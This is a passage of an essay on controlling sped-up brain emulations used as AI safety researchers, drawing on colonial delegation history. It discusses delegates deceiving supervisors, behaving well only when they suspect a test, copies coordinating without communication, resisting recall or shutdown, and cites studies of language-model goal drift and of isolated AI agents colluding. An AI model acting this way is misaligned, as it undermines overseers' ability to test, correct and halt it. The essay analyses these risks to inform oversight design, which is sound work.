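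This brings back dependence, the first step of local capture, in a much stronger form. The merchants at Surat relied on Mughal officials for permission to trade, but those officials could not adjust the merchants' moods. Sealing an emulation off leaves it with few possible captors but gives them far more power over it. These people would normally work for the principal, but a principal is often an organisation, and one employee with access to the controls could win the emulation over to his side in an internal dispute.

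### The price of isolation

A principal might accept these risks if isolation kept the work both safe and useful. One critic of emulation research doubts that it can be both, arguing that the research is harmful by default. He expects scientists to learn to reproduce parts of the brain's intelligence long before they can emulate a whole person, and AI developers to use those partial results to build more capable systems.

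He supports this with the record of AI safety research. In his view, researchers who keep to themselves cannot make AI safe, because the problem is too hard for one person or a small group. Researchers who work in the open have not solved it either, and the ideas they shared have meaningfully accelerated AI.

An emulated researcher would face the same dilemma. If the project isolates it, it may lack the criticism it needs to succeed, like the team in Branwen's closed room. If the project connects it to the world, other people and machines can influence it, and its discoveries may help someone else build a dangerous system.

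Speed reduces the benefit of the connection and increases its risk. At *s* = 1,000, a year of human researchers' papers would reach the emulation over a thousand years of its own life, so it would get very little outside help for each year of work. But it would produce results so quickly that a single leak after four calendar days could release more than a decade of research.

The critic objected to the research needed to build a complete emulation, not to running one. He thought an uploaded person would be dangerously powerful and cut off from humanity, but that the danger from AI would probably justify the risk. One reader agreed with most of this but thought the argument too general, and wanted to judge each project by what it would reveal and who could use it. He favoured mapping the wiring of whole brains, which he expected to teach more about human motives than about how to build a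 capable AI.

A principal could treat an emulation's messages in the same selective way, letting published papers in and holding all its results for review. The Mars-500 pilot crew had a limited version of this. Its French and German members received television news every day, while its Russian members received written news three times a week. The papers would keep an emulation informed, but they could also persuade it of things its principal did not want it to believe. They would contain no criticism of its latest work, because the researchers who wrote them would not have seen it.

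A second team of emulations could supply that criticism much faster than human reviewers could. The principal could make such criticism more likely by choosing people who disagreed with the first team. But the second team would become the first team's local society, and over a few subjective decades it might persuade the first team to adopt its aims.

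## What changes when a delegate can be copied and reset?

A principal who feared that one team would win the other to its side could reset both every subjective month, erasing their friendships along with everything else they had learned. No historical principal had this power. The East India Company's directors could replace a servant they no longer trusted, but they would have to learn the new man's character from scratch. They could not send out the old servant as he had been ten years earlier, when they trusted him, or make fifty copies of him.

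An operator with saved states can decide how much any one copy experiences. If the operator replaced an emulation running at *s* = 1,000 after every subjective week, or about every ten minutes of real time, no copy would live more than a subjective week past its saved state. Values change only through experience, so frequent resets might seem to prevent value change.

### Shulman's proposal

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an organisation could use saved states to obtain workers it trusts. All copies of a saved state have the same loyalties when they start. The organisation could therefore put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, observe their software directly, and apply what it learned to untested copies. It would start its workers from a state that had passed, and delete each worker after a limited time,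 before new experiences could change its values.

Shulman, writing about whole societies, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly accept deletion for the group's aims. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one saved emulation. Two governments that distrusted each other could send out joint inspection teams and reset them regularly, so that neither side could use what the inspectors learned to plan an attack. He thought governments might use these methods to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

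A principal who only wanted loyal researchers could use the same procedure without relying on salaries, promotion or the fear of dismissal. But the copies would have to accept deletion, and Shulman expected emulations that cared mainly about themselves to try to escape.

### What a staged test can show

The Company could ask a young man's acquaintances whether he was honest, but it could not see whether he would refuse a bribe in Surat before sending him there. An operator could offer a bribe to a copy of a delegate, delete that copy, change one detail and repeat the test on a new copy with no memory of the first.

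Testing many copies of a delegate provides a large sample only if the tester varies the situation. A hundred copies in the same room would probably make nearly the same decision, so they would provide little more evidence than one trial. If the tester chose 300 situations independently and saw no betrayal, a standard statistical rule would put the rate of betrayal in situations of that kind below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

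The emulation might also suspect a test. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality. Any emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect it was being simulated, and he thinks this would make it especially loyal at such moments. A genuine bribe from a rival would look like a test too, so the suspicion would deter disloyalty. But it would also make the tests worse evidence of motive, because a disloyal copy would behave well if it thought someone was watching. Bartle Frere's exaggerations, moreover, built up over months of routine despatches, without any single dramatic temptation of the kind a tester would naturally stage.

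A fresh copy's behaviour also reveals little about what it would be like after thirty years. To find out, the principal could run one copy for thirty subjective years, which would take eleven days at *s* = 1,000, and then restore the saved state. No government has ever been able to see how an official would turn out before appointing him. At the earlier estimate of about $70 million per subjective year, the trial would cost $2.1 billion. It would also show only how that copy turned out, and another with different colleagues and a different problem might develop differently.

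### How short is short enough?

One online proposal took resetting to an extreme. It suggested finding an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and running an emulation of that person at very high speed to take over the world or make sure that AI turned out well. The operator would reset the emulation after every subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of real time at *s* = 1,000. Each run could pass information to the next only through a virtual book or library.

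A reader asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough to prevent value drift. Others replied that nobody could be certain, but that stable, thoughtful people in calm surroundings rarely change their values much in an hour, and have far less opportunity to do so than in a thousand years. This seems right. Another participant preferred a subjective week, which would give the emulation time to write down everything important.

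Besides fearing that the resets would amount to mass murder, the participants worried that the emulation might come to object to them. If it did, it could leave a plan in the book for ending them. The next copy would start out willing to be reset, but it would then read the plan. In response, the proposer suggested choosing someone who was willing at the start and would stay willing for at least an hour.

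That may be harder than it sounds, because a long project would need so many copies. Twenty subjective years of hourly resets would take 175,200 copies. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of writing such a plan, the chance that at least one would do so is about 16 per cent. Weekly resets would reduce the number to about 1,040 but give each copy longer to reconsider.

Hanson thinks that ordinary agreements could replace much of the devotion Shulman wanted. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including when that life will end. But the copy would have to honour the agreement at the end of its life, when doing so would be hardest.

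### What a reset deletes

A reset would do little harm in Stuart Armstrong's example, in which ten copies each work on theorems for a subjective week, or ten minutes of real time at *s* = 1,000. This is because the copies would start with all the mathematics Armstrong knows, and none would need to remember anything after the week ended.

In the same ten minutes, 1,040 copies working for a week each would do twenty years of work in total. They could replace one researcher working for twenty years only if the project divided into about a thousand pieces that a newcomer could finish in a week. Checking a long list of cases might divide that way, but working out what AI systems should pursue probably would not. Someone in the fifteenth year of such a project relies on a sense of which approaches fail, which they gained by trying them.

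Hanson's main practical criticism of Shulman is that innovation could fall greatly if one central emulation allowed only brief copies of itself. Copies that adapted to different tasks would each learn something useful, but there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. The operator could keep the copy that was best on average, but it might be much worse at each task than a specialist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that copies that last at most a working day would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but would give up the chance to learn from their tasks. He still expects such copies to do most of the work in an emulation economy, so he regards the loss as acceptable for routine jobs.

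Hanson also doubts that anyone could hold a mind's values fixed while the rest of it learned. He suspects that Shulman imagined values as a small file that would be easy to store and share among many workers. In a real mind, values may be mixed up with skills and habits, so that when part of the mind adapts to local circumstances, its values change too. Finding and removing those changes could take a lot of work. If Hanson is right, an operator could not simply restore an experienced researcher's old values and leave the experience in place.

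Shulman suggested a way to keep some learning. If a job required preparation, an emulation could prepare first, and the operator could then save its new state and start short-lived copies from it. A research project could repeat this cycle, with a year of study, a round of tests and a new saved state each time.

Each new state would include any change in values that came with the year's learning. If the tests compared each state only with the one before and missed small changes, twenty such changes in the same direction could add up to a large one even though every state had passed. The operator would do better to compare each new state with the first, which would still be available. Directors in London could not compare a servant they had come to doubt with his younger self.

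Comparing a delegate with its original state would reveal changes, but the principal would still have to decide which ones to accept. One commenter on the online essay *A world of competing human emulations* was sure that his values had changed in ten years, and expected a much faster copy of himself to diverge quickly. Someone replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. They do, but only after they have changed, and the principal chose to trust the earlier person.

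An operator could ask the earlier person directly. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed exchange in which two short-lived copies talk and only a yes or no comes out. A researcher twenty years into the project could send a copy to explain its new views to a fresh copy of the original, which would report whether it agreed. This might separate changes the original would have accepted on reflection from those that would have horrified it. However, the older copy would remember which arguments its younger self found hard to resist, so a yes might show only that it had argued skilfully.

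### Leaving notes for the next copy

A less demanding compromise is to restart from the original saved state every time and give each new copy its predecessors' notes. Each copy would resemble the amnesiac H.M., but with a good diary and the ability to learn until the next reset.

In *solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe a test of something similar with human programmers. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems but solved only four.

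One player recalled spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. Players made more progress when a predecessor had left a small job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people, none of whom had long enough to find it.

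Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, so practice might have improved the results. Copies of one person would also find one another's notes easier to follow than strangers'. But they might be worse at catching a mistake like the one in that line of code, because whatever made the first copy overlook it could make the others overlook it too.

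Some knowledge is difficult to write down. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, asks readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends them away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student. He thinks no student would learn to play this way. He was criticizing the language models of the time, which lost what they had learned about his preferences when a session ended. An emulation reset to its original state would also lose what it had learned through practice.

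The notes would also take longer and longer to read. Let *T* be the subjective time between resets, and let *k* be the hours a fresh copy needs to read the notes from one hour of earlier work. The first copy can work for all of *T*, but the second must begin by reading for *k* × *T*. If every copy reads everything before it starts, then

new work by the *n*th copy = *T* × (1 − *k*)^(*n* − 1)

Adding up this series for an endless chain of copies gives

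total new work = *T* / *k*

Suppose the operator resets the emulation every subjective week, and each new copy needs three minutes to read about each hour of earlier work, so that *k* = 0.05. The fifteenth copy would spend just over half its week reading. However long the chain ran, it would never do more than twenty weeks of new work in total. To do twenty years of work with weekly resets, the copies would need notes that took about three and a half seconds to read for each hour of work. Yearly resets would allow twenty years of work even at three minutes per hour, but each copy would have a year in which to change.

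Copies could avoid this limit by reading selectively or by condensing the notes, as some of the relay players did. Whoever condensed the notes would then choose what to leave out, and later copies would never learn it.

### Can drift pass through the notes?

Suppose the twelfth copy grows impatient with its supervisors and writes in the notes that questions about a certain method waste time. The thirteenth copy has the original values, but it reads this as advice from itself and stops raising the subject. By the twentieth copy, the notes may describe keeping the supervisors uninformed as normal procedure. Each copy has changed little during its week, but the project has drifted as far as it might have under one researcher who served for years.

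The notes could also pass on a changed definition. In the earlier example, a researcher's theory of freedom came to permit manipulation. A reset would restore her original horror at manipulation, but if the fresh copy accepted the theory as established, it might build on the theory without working out that it permitted manipulation.

Experiments on language models offer some evidence that a delegate can pick up drift from a record of past conduct. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) had a model trade in a simulated stock market and pursue one goal, such as profit, while receiving messages that favoured another, such as lower emissions. They found that drift came more from the model matching the pattern of its earlier behaviour than from the amount of text since its instructions.

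*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same market to test what happens when one model takes over from another. Drift was measured from 0 to 1, which for a fully invested fund is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. All the newer models, working alone under pressure, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had these same models continue a record in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

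In a related experiment, the models had instructions to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. An emulated researcher could likewise build sound new work on a predecessor's bad assumption.

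These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and they continued the full record of a predecessor's actions, whereas a fresh emulation would read a summary written by another copy. A person can also read about someone else's bad decisions without imitating them. Inheriting a drifted record also had different effects in a simulated emergency room. So the results show that a copy that behaves steadily when fresh may not do so when it starts with notes, but they don't measure the risk for emulations.

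A principal could reduce the risk by controlling what goes into the notes. If each copy left one page per subjective week, an emulation at *s* = 1,000 would produce about 143 pages a day. The supervisor in the earlier example checks 200 pages a day, so could read them all. One page might hold a lemma and the reason it matters, but little of the judgement that makes a researcher good. Even one page might be unsafe if a copy wanted to manipulate its successor, because it would have an excellent model of that successor. One critic of a similar scheme argued that a writer without great intelligence could corrupt a reader's values in one page, given a model of the reader and a crude way of searching for the right words.

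### Copies as witnesses

A principal who can make any number of copies might set some of them to watch the others. Rival officials watched one another for London without anyone arranging it, because they had interests of their own. Sir Henry Bulwer's letters from Natal, for example, contradicted Frere's account of the Zulu. If Bulwer had been a copy of Frere, he would probably have repeated Frere's claim of a Zulu conspiracy.

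Copies would be useful against some kinds of misconduct. A fresh copy that compared its views with those of a researcher twenty years older might notice changes that a human supervisor missed, and it would know the excuses it tends to make for itself. It would be bad at spotting any fault already in the saved state, because it would share that fault. It might also sympathise with the researcher. Hanson expects favouritism among copies of the same person to be a worse problem than family favouritism is today, and thinks it could make expert opinions less reliable.

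Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such a failure involves an underlying fault and a coupling factor, which is something the parts share that exposes them all to the fault. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures and environment. Copies of one emulation on one kind of computer would share all of these.

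The usual way to estimate the danger divides each part's risk of failure, *q*, into a shared portion and an independent portion. If *β* is the fraction of the risk that is shared, the chance that all *n* parts fail is approximately

*β* × *q* + ((1 − *β*) × *q*)^*n*

Suppose a principal has three copies, each with a 5 per cent chance of drifting. If the risks were independent, all three would drift with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one chance in 8,000. If half the risk were shared, the probability would be 0.025 + 0.025³, or about one chance in 40.

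| Shared fraction of the risk (*β*) | Chance that all three drift | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000125 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 200 times |

More copies would hardly help if half the risk of drifting were shared. Ten independent copies would all drift about once in ten trillion cases, but with half the risk shared, the chance would still be about one in 40. Sharing the risk also makes it less likely that an honest copy remains to report the others. If at least one of three copies drifted, the chance that all three had would be less than one in a thousand if they were independent, but about one in four if half the risk were shared.

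Nobody knows what *β* would be for emulations. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a widely used industrial standard gives values between 0.5 and 10 per cent for safety equipment, and an older checklist gives 30 per cent for the worst designs. A *β* of one half is therefore high by engineering standards, though engineers rarely deal with parts that share a whole life history. The formula is also pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a common cause always affects every part. An argument might persuade two copies but not a third that had spent its time on other work.

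Engineers remedy this by separating the parts and making them different. A principal could emulate several people instead of copying one, run them on different software and keep their notes separate. Each additional person would need their own scan and tests, and zealots for the same cause would still share a motive to disobey.

Separation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that many had acted together. Those agents were language models, whose aims came from training on text and tasks, whereas an emulation would start with the aims and attachments of a particular person. Their cooperation therefore does not show that emulations would want to cooperate against a principal, but it suggests that an operator should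 not assume isolation will work.

Copies of one person might not need to communicate to coordinate. Each could predict what another copy would do by asking what it would do in that copy's place, and the prediction would probably be right if the copy was recent. If one copy decided to help deceive the supervisors provided the others did too, it could expect that the others had decided the same.

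## Can a fast delegate be recalled?

A principal that caught copies of a researcher deceiving it would want to recall them, as governments and companies recalled officials they no longer trusted. In 1753 the French East India Company decided to remove Joseph-François Dupleix, the governor of its settlements in India, whose wars had become too expensive. It sent one of its directors, Charles Godeheu, to replace him. Dupleix went on governing until Godeheu landed in August 1754. He then sailed home and spent years trying to recover money he said he had spent for the company.

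Dupleix's recall consisted of four acts. Godeheu stopped him from governing and replaced him, and in France Dupleix had to account for what he had done and return to ordinary life. A principal that controls the hardware could stop and replace an emulation more easily than any empire could remove a governor. Holding the emulation to account would be much harder, and so would returning it to ordinary life, since after decades of subjective time it might have no home to go to.

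### Stopping the emulation

An official with a garrison could refuse to leave, but an emulation stops when its processors stop. If an operator takes one second to halt an emulation running at *s* = 1,000, the emulation has at most 17 subjective minutes to react.

The hardware condition is demanding because the principal must control every machine that could run a copy and every saved state from which someone could start one. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind theft", in which a thief runs a stolen copy. A principal should fear it too, because halting the original would not affect a copy on a rival's computers. The principal could also lose control if the emulation managed the data centre's security or won over a technician.

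Other emulations might help a fast delegate resist recall. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent that considers shutdown harmful may have a motive to shield other agents from it, although nobody has shown that such concern leads current models to collude. Emulations that had worked together for decades seem more likely to have this motive.

Even a principal with complete control has to notice the misconduct and decide what to do. Meanwhile the emulation lives through

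*s* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose that at *s* = 1,000 the supervisors take two days to notice a problem, another day to argue about it, and one second to halt the emulation. The emulation will have had more than eight subjective years, about 17 minutes of them during the halt.

A principal can save most of the deciding time by pausing the emulation first and deciding afterwards. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for future AI systems that the law might recognise as persons. A trusted AI without that status would watch for signs of danger and immediately suspend any system that showed them, and a board of humans and AIs would then review the case. A mistaken pause would lose only calendar time. But a false alarm every subjective month, followed each time by a one-day review, would slow the work as much as the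 monthly reviews described earlier.

Pausing an emulation cannot withdraw results that the principal has already used. London's recall of Bartle Frere in 1880 did not undo the Zulu War. If engineers had used an emulation's flawed method to train an AI system, halting the emulation would leave that system running. A project that passed on results as they came would receive 2.7 subjective years' worth of work on the last day before the halt. The emulation might also be the only one who knew which results were unsound, so there is a practical reason to pause it instead of deleting it.

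### Choosing a replacement

Godeheu needed months to reach India, but an operator could start a replacement from a saved state in seconds, and the replacement would already know the work up to the moment of saving. Hanson thinks emulations could save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, which at *s* = 1,000 is about three times a second.

Choosing which state to use is difficult. A copy saved an hour before the offence has nearly all the offender's knowledge, but probably the same motive too. A copy saved twenty years earlier may be trustworthy, but it would have to repeat twenty years of learning.

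Suppose the principal has kept one state for each month of those twenty years, 240 in all, and has a test that the first state passes and the offender fails. It can test the middle state to learn which half contains the change, then keep halving the remaining range in the same way. Eight tests would identify the month in which the emulation first failed. The method works only if the test detects the change and every later state also fails. If the last trustworthy state came before most of the useful work, the principal would have to give up that work or accept a researcher who had begun to drift.

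If the fault was already in the original scan, the principal would have to scan somebody else, which might take longer than sending Godeheu to India.

### Answering for an offence

Officials in India expected to go home and answer for their conduct. Parliament investigated Robert Clive's fortune in 1772 and 1773. The House of Lords tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, from 1788 to 1795 before acquitting him. The threat of trial made sense because the person tried would be the same one who had governed. Alexander and Simon cite the philosopher John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term. Because a person persists over time, others can hold them responsible for past acts and bound by past promises.

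A reset breaks this connection, because a copy restored to a state before the offence did not commit it and cannot remember it. Punishing that copy would be like trying Hastings at seventeen, when he sailed to Bengal as a clerk, for what he did decades later as governor-general. The copy shares the character that led to the offence, so the principal has a reason to watch it closely or not to run it at all. But these would be precautions, like quarantine, and would not imply that the copy had done anything wrong.

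The principal could tell the restored copy what its predecessor did. An honest copy might be appalled and ask for closer supervision, but a copy that sympathised with its predecessor would learn how the supervisors had caught it.

To hold an offending emulation to account, the principal would have to preserve it. The principal could pause the emulation and later run it at human speed for a hearing. The evidence might be better than what the Lords had against Hastings, since Hanson suggests that archived copies could show what an emulation knew and intended.

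Choosing a punishment would be difficult. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds it unclear what punishment means for AI agents, which have no bodies and can copy their information elsewhere. An emulation would at least behave as though it had human fears, so prison might frighten it. But a sentence of one calendar year would last a thousand years for an emulation running at *s* = 1,000.

### Would an emulation fear a reset?

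Dismissal deterred Company servants because what they stood to lose, *V* in the earlier inequality, was large. For a reset, *V* is whatever the emulation believes it would lose, which may be little. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, being replaced by a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. Hanson likewise expects that when a short-lived copy ends, emulations will think of it as a part of themselves that they have chosen not to remember.

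An emulation with that attitude would accept a reset calmly, but it would also hardly fear one. An emulation that regarded a reset as death would have much more to lose, which would also give it a strong reason to hide its faults or try to escape. A principal who selects researchers for their willingness to accept resets therefore makes the threat of a reset much less effective.

The threat would be stronger if the reset erased twenty years of work and friendships, which most people would hate to lose whatever they thought about personal identity. It would be weakest near the end of a copy's life, since a copy due for deletion in an hour has only that hour to lose.

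The principal could instead penalise the offender's fellow copies. Hanson expects all the copies of one person, which he calls a clan, to be liable as a group. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) warns that penalising the wrong AI will not deter the one that did wrong. It proposes companies that humans own and AIs run. Each company would hold the computing power its AIs need for their goals, so a fine would set all of them back. The AIs would then have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and to check on each other.

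Copies of an emulated researcher could share a budget of running time in the same way. Each would have a reason to keep the others from misbehaving. But once one of them had misbehaved, the rest would also have a reason to conceal it.

Some delegates will not respond to any of these penalties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to commit crimes. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. An agent with such instructions is weak evidence about the average emulation, but a zealot like General Gordon might care as little about punishment.

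### Retirement instead of going home

A Company servant who survived Bengal hoped to go home rich. After thirty years abroad, he might find his parents dead and London much changed. An emulation that had worked for thirty subjective years at *s* = 1,000 would find that only eleven days had passed. It might struggle to recall the names of friends who remembered talking to it the week before last. If the original person had survived the scan, they would still be living in the emulation's old home.

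Hanson imagines a different end to a career, in which the emulation retires to a slower speed. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and have to retire after a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, or about five weeks of calendar time. *The Age of Em* explains that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so older emulations eventually cannot compete with younger ones. Slow retirement is cheap because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed.

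Slow retirement is cheap only per calendar year. Thirty subjective years of it would cost the same $2.1 billion as the trial run described earlier, whatever the speed. Living slowly spreads that cost over a longer period, during which computers may become cheaper, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong. Hanson expects instability in the surrounding society to limit how long slow retirees live. The table uses an assumed 1 per cent chance each calendar year that whatever runs the retiree will fail.

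| Speed in retirement | Calendar time for 30 subjective years | Cost per calendar year | Chance of living all 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 3 years | $700 million | 97% |
| Human | 30 years | $70 million | 74% |
| One-tenth human | 300 years | $7 million | 5% |

The risk could be much higher. Hanson said in an interview that the age of emulations might last only a year or two, and that retirees would care greatly about what came next.

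Slowing an emulation down also saves only a limited amount. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an emulation's speed roughly halves the cost of computing but leaves the cost of storing its mind unchanged. Once storage is the main expense, further slowing saves little. Hanson used Grace's figures for the brain to make a middle estimate that the slowest emulations would run at one ten-billionth of human speed. Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds looks a lot like dying. At Hanson's estimate, a thousand calendar years would pass in about three subjective seconds.

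The prospect of a comfortable retirement at human speed could give an emulation some of the same incentive to behave well that the hope of a fortune gave delegates in Bengal. The emulation would lose that retirement through misconduct, so the prospect adds to *V*. An emulated researcher who expected to spend thirty years among humans would also have a selfish reason to make sure its work on AI was sound. Retirement would also let it talk with ordinary people without waiting months for each reply, for the first time in decades.

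Retirement would be a poorer reward in other ways. Rich servants came home to country estates and seats in Parliament, whereas Hanson expects fast emulations to have higher status than slow ones. A retiree would also be cut off from colleagues who kept working at *s* = 1,000, because their whole careers would be over in five weeks. Hanson expects many teams to retire together, though, which would let a retiree keep its friends.

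The emulation would also have to trust its principal to keep the promise of retirement. A Company servant could send money to England before he left Bengal, and he knew of others who had come home rich. An emulation would depend for decades on people who no longer needed its work. If a second researcher started when the first retired, it would see at most five weeks of that retirement during its own career, which is little evidence that the principal keeps its promises. A principal who used many copies might be unable to afford the promise. Retiring the 1,040 weekly copies in the earlier example at human speed would cost about $73 billion a year.

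### Wrongs done in the name of safety

Some of what a principal could do to an emulation might be wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if an AI system has interests that matter morally, the process of making it safe could easily wrong it.

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company puts Emma in staged situations, including false escapes, to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. One stage of this process lasts about ten million subjective years. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including by deceiving her, making her work without fair pay and giving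 her no political voice. Several of the ten directly concern deleting, resetting and pausing an emulation.

Deletion may destroy a person who has done nothing wrong. The company could claim self-defence, but Bradley and Saad reply that many of the copies it deletes pose no immediate threat. The company also created the danger knowingly, which weakens that claim.

A reset is less clear-cut. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, but resetting an emulation by twenty years would remove most of what it had become. If the principal reset it because it had reached unwelcome conclusions, that would also resemble what they call brainwashing.

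Pausing seems closest to confinement, which they consider wrong for an innocent person however much freedom the prison allows. Alexander and Simon think suspension takes away much less than prison does, because a prisoner lives through the detention and loses those years of life, whereas a suspended system experiences nothing and can resume where it stopped. They argue that suspension restricts a system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's, but does not violate its right to continued existence. The system would need regular reviews and a representative, because a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. A long pause could still hurt an emulation, since the people it loved would grow old without it.

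The company might say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned this way, they would together create the race each feared. They see a strong presumption against aligning a mind like Emma, even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that she has interests comparable to a human's, because the process involves so many copies and so much subjective time. They do not claim that doing it ethically is impossible.

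### Consent and a way out

The obvious reply is to use volunteers. Bradley and Saad doubt that consent would help Emma, because the company would need her consent before she had a mind capable of giving it. The objection is much weaker for an emulation of one adult, who could read the terms before the scan. They also say consent must be informed, which is hard when safety tests depend on deception. A volunteer might agree to staged tests in general without knowing when they would happen, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo.

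Their remaining objection is that, after thirty subjective years, the researcher may no longer consent to terms that the volunteer accepted a fortnight earlier. A Company servant could resign and take a ship home, but an emulation whose only alternative to work is deletion has no comparable way to leave. Its continued cooperation is therefore poor evidence of consent. Slow retirement would give it another alternative and so make a right to resign meaningful.

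Retirement would also help with saved copies. Bradley and Saad argue that keeping backups of Emma reduces the risk of wrongful destruction only by multiplying cases of wrongful creation, and they ask what would stop the company from eventually destroying the backups. A principal could set aside money to run each stored researcher in retirement later. But this would do nothing for copies it had already deleted, because Bradley and Saad argue that benefits to one copy cannot make up for wrongs to another, just as a gift to a stranger does not repay the victim of a theft.

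These arguments still allow a principal to stop a dangerous emulation. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) treats moral concern for AI systems as compatible with interrupting and correcting them, but recommends that researchers minimize deletion and irreversible changes.

Such restraint could also make an emulation easier to control. Alexander and Simon argue that a system would be less likely to resist its off-switch if it had a credible guarantee that suspension was reversible. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will affect how they behave. The guarantee would make a pause less frightening and so less useful as a deterrent. Most principals should probably accept that, because stopping an emulation quickly matters more than frightening it.

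The hardest case is an emulation that has tried to do something catastrophic. If the principal has promised never to delete it, somebody must guard its saved state indefinitely against thieves who might run it. Alexander and Simon's legal test requires the least restrictive adequate measure. Suspension would be adequate only while the storage was secure. If the principal could no longer protect the saved state, deletion might be the only adequate measure left, and volunteers should know that before they agree to a scan.

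## Can a slower principal still judge the work?

A principal can recall a delegate for bad work only after noticing that the work is bad. When a ledger from Bengal reached London, the directors understood its prices, debts and cargoes, and could compare the figures with what the ships brought home. They could also follow the clauses of a treaty, even if it arrived late. An emulated researcher could deliver a result in a fraction of a second, but its principal might still have no idea whether the result was right.

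### Local knowledge and accumulated thought

A Company servant knew more than the directors mostly because he had seen the place and they had not. He could report what he saw in words they already understood. If he lied, someone else on the spot could contradict him, as Sir Henry Bulwer contradicted Bartle Frere.

An emulated researcher's advantage over its supervisor would be the concepts, arguments and judgement it had built up over years of study. A supervisor who received every note the emulation had made in thirty subjective years would have all its information but would still need to learn the subject.

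Officials abroad also drew on some accumulated thought. Frere's thirty-three years in the Indian service shaped how he read every report from the frontier. But London could consult other men with similar careers, whereas nobody outside would have spent thirty years on the emulation's theory. How much this matters depends on what the emulation produces.

### A machine-checked proof

Suppose the emulation spends twenty subjective years proving a theorem and writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checking program is small enough for people to audit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that nobody then has to trust the reasoning of whoever wrote the proof. The principal could accept the theorem even if it believed the emulation was disloyal.

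The principal would not need to understand the proof either. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own proofs, so a team under Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The formal proof in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) is 1,945,081 lines long, too many for people to inspect one by one, so they review the definitions and the statement of the theorem instead.

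That review is still necessary because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that "disproves" Fermat's last theorem by allowing zero as one of the numbers.

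Anyone who knows arithmetic could catch those mistakes, but others are harder to catch. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements in statistical learning theory that survived several rounds of an AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples.

A person could find them because the statements used concepts that people already had. But a theorem from an emulation's fifteenth year might use definitions from its twelfth, which rest on others from its eighth. The researcher whose theory of freedom came to permit manipulation could write a correct Lean proof that a certain AI system would always preserve freedom. The principal would have to read her definition of freedom closely enough to notice that it allowed manipulation. Definitions are usually far shorter than proofs, so this is manageable for as long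 as somebody outside can follow them.

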